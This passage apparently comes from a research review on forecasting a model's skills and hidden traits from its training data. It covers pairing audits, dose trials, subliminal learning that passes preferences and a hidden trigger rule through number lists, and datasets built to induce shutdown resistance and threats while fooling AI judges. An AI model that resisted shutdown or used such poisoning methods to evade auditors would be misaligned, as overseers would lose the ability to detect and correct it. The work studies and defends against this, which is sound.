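To count pairings, an auditor scans a dataset with software, which finds a face and a voice together in 300,000 hours of video. Staff then watch 500 clips and find that the visible person is the speaker in 40% of them, because the rest have narrators, dubbing or an interviewer off screen. That leaves about 120,000 hours. Other software groups these by person and finds 400,000 people, 3,000 of whom have more than ten hours each. If the scanning software runs 50 times faster than the video plays, scanning the whole dataset takes 10,000 GPU-hours. This step creates an index of private people's faces and voices, so the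 auditor should delete the index after counting.

*Probing.* The auditor trains a probe on 20,000 of these people and tests it on 2,000 others. Each person's photograph and recording must come from different videos, or the probe could match a studio's appearance to its echo. The loss is $\log_2 20$, or 4.32 bits, without the photograph and 4.29 bits with it, so the photograph provides 0.03 bits of usable information. A probe that picked the right voice 10% of the time would reduce the loss by about that much.

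*Bridges.* Another 50,000 people appear in captioned photographs and in podcasts that give their names, but not in any video. A model could connect their faces with their voices through their names. This might let it recognise more people, but would do little to help it match the faces and voices of strangers, whose names are not in the data.

In a dose trial, the auditor trains models of three sizes on none, a tenth or all of the face-and-voice footage, and replaces whatever is left out with footage that doesn't show the speaker. The table gives invented scores for these models on the stranger test.

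| Parameters | No pairing | A tenth of it | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| 400 million | 5% | 5% | 7% |
| 1.6 billion | 5% | 6% | 9% |

The full model is 64 times larger than the largest of these, which is three more fourfold steps. If the score continues to rise by about 1.5 points per step, the full model will reach about 13% and fail. But the scores with the full dose are 1, 2 and 4 points above chance, so the advantage may be doubling with each step. If so, the full model will reach 37% and pass easily.

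The data can't show which curve is right, because with 2,000 test photographs, chance alone could change each score by about a point. If training data grows in proportion to model size, the full model also needs about 4,000 times more computation than the largest trial model, compared with a factor of 100 in the study above. The auditor could repeat the trials with line-ups of two or five voices, where small differences are easier to see, much as van Adrichem and colleagues did with hints.

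The auditor might forecast a 50% chance that the model will pass the stranger test. If the largest trial model already scored 45% on the presenter test with the full dose and 5% without the pairing, a forecast of 90% would be reasonable for that test.

### What would it cost?

The table gives rough estimates for this example.

| Step | Staff time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | 2 weeks | 4,000 |
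| Counting | 4 weeks | 10,000 |
| Probing | 2 weeks | 200 |
| Bridges | 2 weeks | 200 |
| Dose trials | 8 weeks | 11,000 |
| Forecast | 1 week | almost none |

The figure for dose trials is based on 27 training runs, with three random starts for each size and dose, and 100 tokens per parameter, as in *DataDecide*. It also includes tuning the smallest model. Lourie and colleagues (2026) found that small models are so sensitive to their settings that an accurate extrapolation took 256 combinations of settings at each size. Trying that many on the smallest model here would take only about 1,000 GPU-hours, but the larger models would take far more.

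On the same assumptions, training the full model would take about 4.4 million GPU-hours. The whole audit would use about 0.6% of that, which would cost roughly $50,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, and would also take 19 weeks of one person's time.

A dose trial covers only one pairing, and a dataset with 50 kinds of information has 1,225 possible pairs. Running dose trials for all of them would take about three times as much compute as training the model. Probing every pair would take about 6% as much. The auditor therefore has to rely on probes to choose which pairings to study further, and may drop one that only a large model can use.

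### Which steps can existing tools do?

Tools for listing and counting already work on very large text collections. *Essential-Web* labels each document's topic, type, complexity and quality, and *Organize the Web* (2025) describes another way to sort web pages into categories people can understand. *Data Caricatures* (2025) searched more than 16 terabytes of compressed text for one variety of English, using 20 CPU cores. *TokenSmith* (2025) lets researchers search and edit pretraining data and see which data a model received between two points in training.

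AI agents could reduce the staff time needed for checks by hand. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes an agent that uses 11 tools to audit a collection of Slovak web pages. It can count documents and compare websites without limit, but each document it reads uses up part of a fixed budget. An auditor faces much the same trade-off between quick counts and slow checks by hand.

Pairings between different kinds of data are harder to count. The closest existing audit to the faces example is *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), which examined captions, text inside images, web addresses, photo metadata and the positions of faces in a public dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced the dataset, warns that a name in a caption may not belong to the person in the picture. The dataset's download software also blurs faces automatically, so an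 auditor who counted faces in the original images would overestimate what a model could learn from the blurred ones.

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) counts pairs of concepts in the captions used to train CLIP models and compares the counts with the models' accuracy. A frequent pairing can also give a model a bias instead of a skill. The paper found that LLaVA, which is built on CLIP, tends to answer "yes" to questions about things that often occur together, even when the correct answer is no.

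Nobody has published a demonstration of the later steps on the full training data of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The largest models in *DataDecide* had 1 billion parameters, and the largest used by Gu and colleagues had 6.9 billion. The biology-filtering experiment was close to a dose trial for a sensitive capability, but it used only one size of model, so it could not show how the effect of a dose changes with scale. *ImageBind* showed that bridges work but did not predict from the data how well each one would work.

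## Has anyone predicted a model's unexpected traits from its data?

Several teams have tried to predict a model's unexpected traits from its data, but no published trial has forecast a sensitive capability of a large model from its pretraining data. Most of the trials concern fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a much smaller dataset. They also test predictions of behaviour (what a model tends to do) rather than capability (what it can do). For example, a model may be able to work out where a photograph was taken but usually decline to do so. The trials are still useful because the researchers forecast a dataset's effect and then checked whether they were right.

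### Imitating the effect of fine-tuning

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, estimated what fine-tuning would do to a model without carrying it out. Their method has four steps:

1. Run every example in the dataset through the untouched model, and record the model's internal numbers at the end of each example, in every layer (one of the successive stages of its computation).
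2. Average these numbers over all the examples. This gives a "signature" $h^{(l)}$ of the dataset for each layer $l$.
3. Ask the model test questions, such as "What is your favourite animal?". While it answers, add a multiple of the signature to its internal numbers $a^{(l)}$:

$$\tilde a^{(l)}=a^{(l)}+\alpha\,h^{(l)}$$

4. Count how often the answers show the trait. That share is the forecast.

Four of the datasets came from earlier research on how traits pass between models through data that looks unrelated to them. A model told to love pandas, Ronald Reagan, New York City or the UK wrote the data, and filters then removed every visible trace of the preference. The other four datasets contained ordinary instructions or program code, and the question was whether training on them would make the model give more unsafe answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter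 model.

| Trait and training data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names pandas as favourite | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Names New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |
| Names Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| Names the UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Unsafe answers: instructions on safety topics | 40.75% | 41.85% | 47.25% |
| Unsafe answers: instructions on other topics | 40.75% | 44.85% | 52.10% |
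| Unsafe answers: secure code | 40.75% | 47.85% | 45.05% |
| Unsafe answers: insecure code | 40.75% | 45.40% | 44.85% |

The forecasts got the direction right in seven of eight tests, but always predicting an increase would have got the same number right. The predicted sizes were often far off. With instructions on other topics, unsafe answers rose by 4.1 points, while the forecast was a rise of 11.35. Across the four tests of unsafe answers, the forecasts missed by 4.0 points on average, compared with 4.2 for predicting no change.

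Wang and colleagues compared their method with weaker baselines than that. A keyword search found nothing suspicious in the four preference datasets, and neither did GPT-4o, even with a prompt explaining that such data can carry hidden traits. Adding random numbers in place of the signature did not reveal the preferences either. So the method detected something that reading the data had missed, at least for pandas and the UK.

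It also flagged nothing in four tests on ordinary versions of the preference data. However, the team ignored any change below a threshold, which varied between models and tasks.

The choice of $\alpha$ is a bigger problem. The team tried values from 0 to 8 and kept the one that brought out the trait most strongly while the model still wrote coherently. This favours forecasts of an increase, since $\alpha=0$ leaves the model unchanged. The forecast also depends heavily on $\alpha$. For the instructions on other topics, it was 46.9% at $\alpha=1$, which was quite close to the truth, and 52.1% at $\alpha=2$, but it fell to 1.1% at $\alpha=3$ because the model had stopped making sense. A forecaster would need a rule for choosing $\alpha$ in advance.

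The method took between a tenth and just over a quarter of the GPU time of fine-tuning. That saving hardly matters at this scale, because the longest fine-tuning run took about two hours on one chip, and a developer could fine-tune the model and test the result. The saving would be far greater for pretraining, but the method's first step needs a model that has already learned to represent the data. A new model can't do this before pretraining, so an auditor would have to use an older or smaller one.

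### Asking an AI to read the data

A simpler approach is to show the dataset to a capable language model and ask what training on it would do. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) introduces 6,575 datasets for testing this, each with about 150 questions and answers. Training a small model on any of these datasets increases one of eight behaviours that readers would not expect from its text, such as threatening the user, resisting shutdown or talking as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

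Many of the datasets came from an evolutionary search. One language model wrote short descriptions of possible datasets, and another turned each description into examples. The team fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the examples and measured the behaviour. Descriptions scored well if the behaviour increased and the data still looked harmless to AI judges, and the best descriptions became the starting point for the next round. For other datasets, the team trained a model to rewrite real answers, or had a model with the trait answer ordinary questions and then removed the answers that revealed the trait. A different AI judge checked all 9,119 candidate datasets, and the team kept those that still made a model trained on them show the behaviour more often than the original model did.

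Three versions of GPT-5.6 then acted as auditors, each reading a whole dataset and choosing one of the eight behaviours. All three chose wrongly for 20% of the datasets, whereas three random guessers would all be wrong for about 67%. The task was harder without the list of behaviours. Claude Opus 4.8 could make up to four guesses per dataset, and a judge found a full match for 19% of datasets and a partial match for another 37%.

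Ye and colleagues also gave 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers. After the study, Ye and colleagues found that many datasets caused several behaviours, so they changed the scoring to accept any of them. The table shows both ways of scoring.

| Who guessed | Named the intended behaviour | Named any behaviour the data caused |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 50% |
| 21 researchers | 21% | 63% |
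| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 86% |

The scores in the second column overstate everyone's forecasting skill. About 67% of these datasets made the model resist shutdown more, so someone who predicted that every time, without looking at any of the datasets, would have beaten the researchers. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's extra successes in that column also came from predicting more resistance.

The multiple-choice test included no harmless data, so nobody knows how often the auditors would have raised a false alarm. Ye and colleagues told the auditors that every dataset had an effect. An early version offered "none of the above", but they dropped it because the auditors chose it too often. The scores therefore show how well an AI can tell which effect a dataset has once it knows there is one. On the other hand, the search had favoured datasets that fool AI judges, so auditors might do better on data not designed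 to mislead them.

Even someone who read the data perfectly would be wrong about some training runs, because the same dataset can produce different results in different runs. When the team fine-tuned fresh models on 540 datasets from a follow-up collection, only 66% of the datasets produced their intended behaviour strongly enough to pass again.

### Forecasts that include harmless data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether a dataset would cause a problem at all. They fine-tuned 17 models on a selection of 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. Six datasets contained only checked answers on subjects like astronomy and law. Others were ordinary conversations, some with bad examples mixed in. They counted a failure only if it increased clearly more than it did when the same model was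 trained on harmless data.

In their forecaster, an AI agent reads 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and reports any harmful patterns. A second model uses the report to score how strongly the data pushes towards each failure. A simple formula then estimates the probability of each failure from its score, how often it arose in earlier fine-tuning runs, and how often the model showed it before fine-tuning.

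For the final test, the team used the five strongest models and nine datasets, none of which it had used to fit the formula. This gave 426 cases, and the failure increased in 95 of them. Given a random case with an increase and a random case without one, the forecaster gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the scores from reading the data, the figure was still about 74%, so a good part of the forecaster's success came from information about which failures are common.

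Frontier models given only a sample of the data and a question scored between 48% and 65% on the same measure. When half the cases had an increase and half did not, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time, no better than chance. The same model did very well on Ye and colleagues' datasets. The two tests differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the worse result here is that the model also had to recognise when there would be no increase.

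Frontier models made better forecasts when they were shown how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data. For the three frontier models tested this way, the range rose from 57–64% to 72–76%. This is encouraging for proxy models, but it comes from fine-tuning on a thousand examples. Chen and colleagues did not test pretraining, which they list as future work.

### What has anyone forecast about pretraining?

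The closest trial is *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026), which used word counts from a pretraining corpus to forecast which facts a model would learn, and when. Each fact has a right answer and a wrong alternative. For the capital of France, for example, one can count how much more often "Paris" appears than "Rome", both overall and after the one or two words just before the answer. A model counts as having learned a fact once it consistently gives the right answer a clearly higher probability than the alternative.

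Picozzi fitted the forecasting formula on one set of facts and applied it unchanged to new ones, in three models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Its predictions of whether a model had learned a fact were right 79% to 85% of the time. That figure is hard to judge alone, because if a model learned 80% of the facts, always predicting "learned" would be right 80% of the time. Better evidence is that forecasts of the training step at which a model learned a fact were typically off by a factor of 1.7 to 2, which was more accurate than assuming that the model learns every fact at the same time.

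Counting neighbouring words misses evidence further away in the text, a weakness Picozzi measured with an invented language. Some facts, chosen at random, could be predicted from the words just before the answer, while others required more of the context. The earliest facts in the second group took about 4.3 times as many training steps to learn. Skills such as recognising a writer's style probably depend on evidence spread over whole pages, so short-range counts may be of little use for predicting them.

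*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) proposes using the similarity between a corpus's word frequencies and a test's as a proxy for a model's zero-shot performance. This similarity takes even less compute to calculate, and it could help an auditor notice that a corpus covers a test's subject. But it ignores which words occur together, so it cannot measure a pairing.

Other work suggests that counting how often things appear in the training data is not enough to predict how a model will generalize. A model may read that Mary grew up in France and writes in French, and infer that French is her native language although this appears nowhere in the text. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) tests when models can build on their knowledge in this way, across 11 models and 70 kinds of fact. Models extended a new kind of fact to unfamiliar cases better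 when a simple probe could already read the related older fact from their internal numbers. How often the subjects appeared in the pretraining text did not explain this. The probe forecasts well, but it only works on a model that has already been pretrained.

### The hindsight problem

In most well-known cases of incidental learning, people noticed a skill first and then looked for its cause. Researchers searched the training data of GPT-2 and PaLM after finding that the models could translate. After Claude named Kelsey Piper as the author of a draft, people thought of Piper's many signed articles as a possible explanation. Each case shows that a skill appeared and the data contained a matching pairing, but a forecaster needs to know how often such pairings are followed by a skill.

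The cases are evidence about $P(\text{pairing}\mid\text{skill})$, but a forecast needs $P(\text{skill}\mid\text{pairing})$, which can be very different. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairings and 20 of them each lead to a surprising skill. A researcher who traces those 20 skills back to the data will find a pairing every time, but a forecaster who raised an alarm for every pairing would be wrong 98% of the time.

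Hardly anyone writes about a pairing that led to nothing. Lip reading in general models is a partial exception, though the evidence there is thin. Studies that test a whole range of cases partly avoid this problem. Udandarao and colleagues, for example, counted all the concepts in 27 existing tests, including those that models recognised badly. But researchers already knew that such models could recognise objects. A study like that can show how accuracy varies with a concept's frequency, but not how often a new kind of pairing produces a new kind of skill.

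### Designing a fair test

A fair test would need cases in which the skill never appears, and forecasts that nobody could adjust afterwards. It could work as follows:

1. *Start with an open corpus.* Anyone should be able to check the counts. *LMEnt* (2025) offers a useful starting point for facts, a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens with 400 million labelled mentions of people, places and other things. Its questions are already sorted by how many passages mention both the subject and the answer. Pairings of images with text would need a corpus such as DataComp's.
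2. *Draw the pairings at random.* The organisers list the kinds of information in the corpus and draw perhaps 200 harmless pairings by lot, so that nobody can favour ones with a famous skill attached. For each, they write a test of the skill it might teach.
3. *Toss a coin for each pairing.* Heads, it stays in the corpus. Tails, the organisers remove it as thoroughly as they can. One training run can then test all 200, because the kept and removed pairings serve as each other's controls.
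4. *Register the forecasts.* Before training starts, each forecaster gives a probability that the model will pass each test. The pass marks, the prompts and any extra training for elicitation are fixed and public by then.
5. *Include simple rivals.* One forecaster should know only how often skills appeared in earlier models. Another should see the tests and the size of the model but not the data. An audit is worth paying for only if it beats them both.
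6. *Train several models and test them blind.* Testers should not know the forecasts or the coin tosses. Several random starts would show how often a skill appears in one run and not in the next.

One weakness of the coin tosses is that removal is never complete, and a model may still learn a skill through a bridge or from related text, as the larger PaLM model did when it kept most of its translation score. But the forecasters should have to predict this too. To be sure that some pairings are absent, the organisers could add a few invented ones, like Gu and colleagues' made-up biographies, to one copy of the corpus and leave them out of another.

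The test needs many cases where the skill is absent. An audit that raises no false alarms in 60 such cases could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 5%, because at that rate it would raise none in 60 cases about 5% of the time.

A suitable way to score the forecasts is the Brier score, which Chen and colleagues also used. If $p_i$ is the forecast for case $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the skill appeared and 0 if it did not, then

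$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster does best on average by stating an honest probability. Chen and colleagues' forecaster scored 0.134. Always answering 25%, roughly the rate in the cases they used to fit the forecaster, would have scored 0.174.

The score also shows how hindsight affects a forecaster's reputation. Suppose two of ten pairings produce a skill. One forecaster gives all ten a probability of 90%. Another knows only that skills are rare and gives all ten 20%. The third, an auditor, gives 70% to the two that produce a skill and to two others, and 10% to the remaining six.

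| Forecaster | Score on the two skills that appeared | Score on all ten pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Always 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Auditor | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Across all ten pairings, the forecaster who always predicts that the skill will appear scores worst by a wide margin, and the auditor scores only a little better than someone who never looked at the data. Counting only the skills that made the news would make the first forecaster look almost perfect.

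### How false alarms add up

Even a small error rate is likely to produce false alarms when an audit checks many pairings. Suppose each check has a 5% chance of flagging a pairing that leads to nothing. After 20 such pairings, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

Now take the earlier dataset with 50 kinds of information and 1,225 possible pairings. Suppose that 1% of them, about 12, would lead to a sensitive capability, and that the audit catches 80% of those. If $\pi$ is the share of pairings that matter, $s$ the share of these that the audit catches and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are right is

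$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

With these numbers, the audit raises about 10 correct alarms and 61 false ones, so one alarm in seven is correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would leave 12 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would be correct. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for pretraining data.

An auditor can tolerate many false alarms if checking them takes little computing and money. At the earlier estimate of 11,000 GPU-hours per dose trial, checking all 70 or so alarms would take about 18% as much computing as training the full model. Each trial would cost about $22,000. If catching a sensitive capability in time were worth $1 million, and a trial were sure to reveal it, a trial would be worthwhile for any pairing with more than a 2.2% chance of producing one, and one in seven is well above that.

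Dose trials also make mistakes. If they too caught 80% of the real cases and raised false alarms 5% of the time, about eight correct alarms and three false ones would remain, and the two rounds together would have missed about four of the 12 capabilities. This optimistically assumes that the errors in the two rounds are unrelated. A probe and a small trial model could both learn the same easy clue, such as the tourist agency's logo, and raise the same false alarm.

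## Which capabilities would an audit of pairings miss?

An audit can also miss a skill that the model later learns. Some skills can arise without any pairing that counting would find. One route is through bridges, and the audit described earlier includes a search for them, but at least five other routes need a different kind of check.

### Matching two collections without any links

Suppose two maps show the same 50 towns, one labelled in English and the other in a script you cannot read. If you turn one map until its dots line up with the other's, you can translate every town name without a dictionary. The same method can work for translating words between languages. A network can give each word a position, as a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses lie close together. "Cat" lies near "dog" in English, and their Spanish equivalents lie near each other too.

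Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) tested a method of this kind, by Alexis Conneau and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*. A program learns the positions of English words from English text alone, and of Spanish words from Spanish text alone. It then trains one network to move the English words and another to distinguish them from the Spanish words, until the second can no longer do so. The program makes a small dictionary from the closest matches and uses it to correct the alignment.

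With no translations to learn from, the program correctly translated 82% of the English test words into Spanish. It got 33% to 47% right for Turkish, Hungarian and Polish. It usually got almost none right for Finnish, Estonian and Greek, although about one run in ten went much better. Using a Finnish collection of 1.7 billion words did not help. The program's accuracy for Spanish fell to nearly zero when the English and Spanish texts came from different fields, such as medicine and parliamentary debates. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2020) describes a later method that got 14% to 56% right for Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese and Thai.

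Matching can also threaten privacy. Many companies store documents as embeddings, and embeddings from different models are incompatible. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built vec2vec, which learns to convert one model's embeddings into another's. They trained it on a million passages embedded by each model, with no passage in common. Between ordinary text models, it picked the right match out of 8,192 passages 82% to 100% of the time. The range was 1% to 100% for medical records and 0% to 72% for conversions to or from CLIP.

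Someone who stole a database of embeddings could use this to recover part of the text. For some pairs of models, the reconstructions revealed information about up to 80% of 50 test emails, as judged by GPT-4o.

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, went further and matched images with text. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $y_j$ the embedding of caption $j$. Their method, GeoWarP, looks for a rotation $W$ and a set of matches $T$ that minimise

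$$\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,\lVert Wx_i-y_j\rVert^2$$

where $T_{ij}$ is positive if the method matches image $i$ with caption $j$, and zero otherwise. If the matches were known, the best rotation would be easy to calculate, and the other way round, so the program alternates between the two. To get a first guess, it sorts each collection into 30 clusters and looks for the way of matching clusters that best preserves the similarities among them.

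With GeoWarP, an average of 15.4% of captions ended up closer to an image than its true caption did. Chance would give 50%, and CLIP, which learned from true pairs, gets 0.06%. When the images and captions came from separate collections, GeoWarP's figure was 23.6%. GeoWarP usually got the type of scene or object right but missed the details.

This is reassuring about the most sensitive skills. At 15.4%, about 154,000 of a million captions would rank above the right one, so nobody could identify a stranger that way. But an auditor could be wrong to dismiss 20 true pairs as too few to matter. On a test of sorting photographs into ten categories, GeoWarP with 20 pairs did at least as well as five of seven rival methods with 1,000.

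Auditors can estimate the risk by measuring how similarly two collections are organised. One such measure explained 69% of the variation in GeoWarP's success across data from medicine, chemistry, astronomy and other fields. Søgaard and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between a similar measure and translation accuracy, though only across eight language pairs. Both measures require some items with known matches, which Schnaus and colleagues call an important limitation. This is less of a problem for auditors, who can collect a few hundred matched items for the measurement and keep them out of the training data.

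It is unclear whether these measurements would carry over to larger models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that image and text models agree on which items are close neighbours, but that the models' overall similarity does not grow with scale.

All of these programs were built for matching, so they don't show that ordinary pretraining does the same thing. The larger PaLM model could still translate after Briakou and colleagues removed the bilingual text they had detected. It may have matched languages by their structure, or it may have learned from translations that the filtering missed.

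### Clues scattered across documents

A clue in one document may reveal almost nothing until a model combines it with clues in others. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but no document identified it as Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, and the team added small errors to the distances so that the model could not match them with figures it had memorised.

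One distance places the hidden city somewhere on a circle. A second circle normally crosses the first at two points, and a third identifies the right one. The models were trained on about 5,000 statements for each of five hidden cities. When asked for a city's real name, they gave the right one 56% of the time, with none of the statements in the prompt and no written reasoning. They could also use what they had inferred to choose a typical food of the hidden city, giving the right answer an average probability of 57% even though the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

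Another task shows how small each clue can be. The models learned from single tosses of biased coins, some of which landed heads 70% of the time and others 80%. If $h(p)$ is the entropy of a toss with probability $p$ of heads, and the two biases are equally likely, one toss reveals

$$h(0.75)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[h(0.7)+h(0.8)\big]\approx 0.01\text{ bits}$$

about which bias the coin has. By the team's calculation, it takes at least 122 tosses to tell the two apart with 90% confidence. Yet the probabilities that the trained models gave were enough to identify the bias for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. An auditor who measured the documents one at a time would find a hundredth of a bit in each and probably move on.

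The results were unreliable, and Treutlein and colleagues doubted that models of the time could make such inferences in situations that matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they compared, and both models are now long out of date. The experiments were easier than pretraining in one respect, because the data contained thousands of statements about a few hidden facts and little else. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses related findings, such as models that can describe a behaviour after training only on examples of it.

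An auditor can check for this directly only if they know which fact to look for. One check is to remove every document that states the fact, give an AI agent the rest of the corpus, and ask it to work the fact out. If the agent succeeds, the evidence is still there. If it fails, the trained model might still succeed, since GPT-3.5 learned the cities from training but essentially failed when the team put up to 200 statements in the prompt instead. The team did not let it reason step by step, though, which a modern agent would do. A second check is to fine-tune a model on the remaining documents and ask it about the fact.

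### Traits hidden in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After filtering out any reference to owls, they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers, and the student came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, a GPT-4.1 teacher wrote numbers for a Qwen student.

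Their explanation starts from the shared base model, and a simplified calculation shows how it works. Suppose that the teacher's internal numbers differ from the student's by a small amount $d$. Let $J$ describe how the output for some input changes when the internal numbers change. If the student takes a small training step of size $\eta$ to copy the teacher's output, its internal numbers change by roughly $\eta J^{\top}Jd$. The part of this change that points towards the teacher is proportional to

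$$d^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J d\big)=\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge 0$$

So the training step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Training on lists of numbers can therefore make the student more like the teacher in every respect, including any preference for owls. If the two models started with different weights, the calculation does not guarantee this.

A shared starting point helps a great deal but isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the numbers experiment with small models whose histories they could compare. The table gives results for Pythia, a family of open models. The controls are students trained on numbers from a model with no implanted preference.

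| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median rise among these students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting numbers, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting numbers, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Researchers still disagree about how subliminal learning works. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the model's original ones unchanged, but Tang and colleagues also got the effect without LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a trait transfers more strongly if researchers can also produce it by adding a fixed list of numbers to the ones the model computes as it runs (a correlation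 of 0.75). According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), any explanation has to account for why transfer works better between models that share a base model, and for the decent evidence that it also happens between models that don't.

Most of this work concerns preferences, but skills can also pass from a teacher model to a student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. The teacher then answered 11,000 ordinary requests, and the team removed anything to do with counting or spelling. A student from the same base model reached 59.8% after training on these answers. In a similar test, a student trained on the original model's answers did not improve.

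The same team also passed a hidden rule from one model to another. They trained a teacher model to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none of the prompts with men's names.

Reading such data more carefully would probably not help an auditor, but it would help to find out which model wrote each document and test that model for sensitive skills. This would not always give the right forecast, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student model can pick up a different trait more strongly than the one its teacher had.

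Some of the signal is also in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that kept each number's frequency but destroyed any pattern in the order. The new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in another family, OLMo. An auditor who compared number frequencies with those in the original model's output might notice that something was wrong, but wouldn't know what.

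In one common kind of training, the student writes its own text and learns to match the probability the teacher gives each possible next word, so the signal is not in the text. Tang and colleagues used this method to pass on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. To find the cause, an auditor would have to look at the training method and the teacher.

Pretraining is probably less exposed to subliminal learning than later training. A new model usually starts from random weights, so hardly any text on the web comes from a model with the same starting weights. The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes a model on the output of other models built from the same base.

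### Skills that nobody thinks to list

An audit's dose trials and tests cover only the skills the auditor has thought of. Veo 3, a Google video generator released in 2025, shows how many skills an auditor might need to consider. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave it pictures with instructions and checked whether the resulting videos solved the task. They judged 62 tasks by eye, with 12 videos each, and measured performance on seven more, analysing 18,384 videos in total.

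The tasks included sharpening blurred photographs, solving mazes and showing how to roll a burrito. Given ten attempts at each 5-by-5 maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of them, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced about five months earlier. Veo 3 scored 0.77 at finding the edges of objects, while the best specialised system scored 0.90. It did worse than chance on visual puzzles that required reflecting or rotating a shape. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of visual reasoning and concluded only that it had "some potential".

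An auditor would probably have named many of these skills. Finding edges, separating objects from their background and colouring old photographs are standard computer vision problems that had tests long before Veo. Few people would have listed rolling a burrito, but an auditor only needs to name the sensitive skills.

Two auditors working separately could estimate how many skills they had both overlooked, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose that one lists 60 sensitive skills and the other 50, with 30 in common. The second auditor found half of the first one's skills, so the second list probably contains about half of all the skills there are. That gives a total of

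$$\frac{60\times 50}{30}=100$$

Together, the two lists contain 80 different skills, so about 20 are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because auditors with similar training tend to think of and overlook the same skills.

Wiedemer and colleagues write that Veo 3 was "neither trained nor adapted for" these tasks. This is credible if it means that its developers didn't set out to teach them. But the web is full of puzzle videos, drawing lessons and photo-editing demonstrations, some of which show a task and its solution in one clip. The paper does not report a search of the training data for such clips, and outsiders can't do one because Google has not published the data.

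Veo 3 separated objects from their background better when the prompt asked for a green background (0.74) than for a white one (0.66). The team suggests that this may be because green screens are widely used. Film-makers use them to cut out an actor and add a different background, and a video that shows the shot before and after this change pairs a scene with the actor's outline. If Veo 3 learned from such videos, an auditor with access to the data could have found and counted them.

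### Skills that arrive later

Some of Veo 3's abilities may not have come from the video model. Google's service uses a language model to rewrite each prompt, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this model probably solved the Sudokus. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes by itself. If the language model did solve the Sudokus, an audit of Veo 3's videos could not have predicted that result, because the skill came from connecting two models. Connecting a model to web search or a lip-reading program can add skills in the same way.

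A model can also combine skills it has learned. Treutlein and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 simple functions, such as adding 14, under meaningless names, and gave it practice at combining some of them. They then tested it on combinations of the others. The models beat the baseline by 6 percentage points when applying one function to the result of another, and by 20 points when adding or subtracting functions. The ability was weak, but the models were from 2024. An auditor can't test every combination, since just 50 skills give 19,600 sets of three. It would be more practical to start with a harmful task, break it into steps and check whether the model is likely to learn each one.

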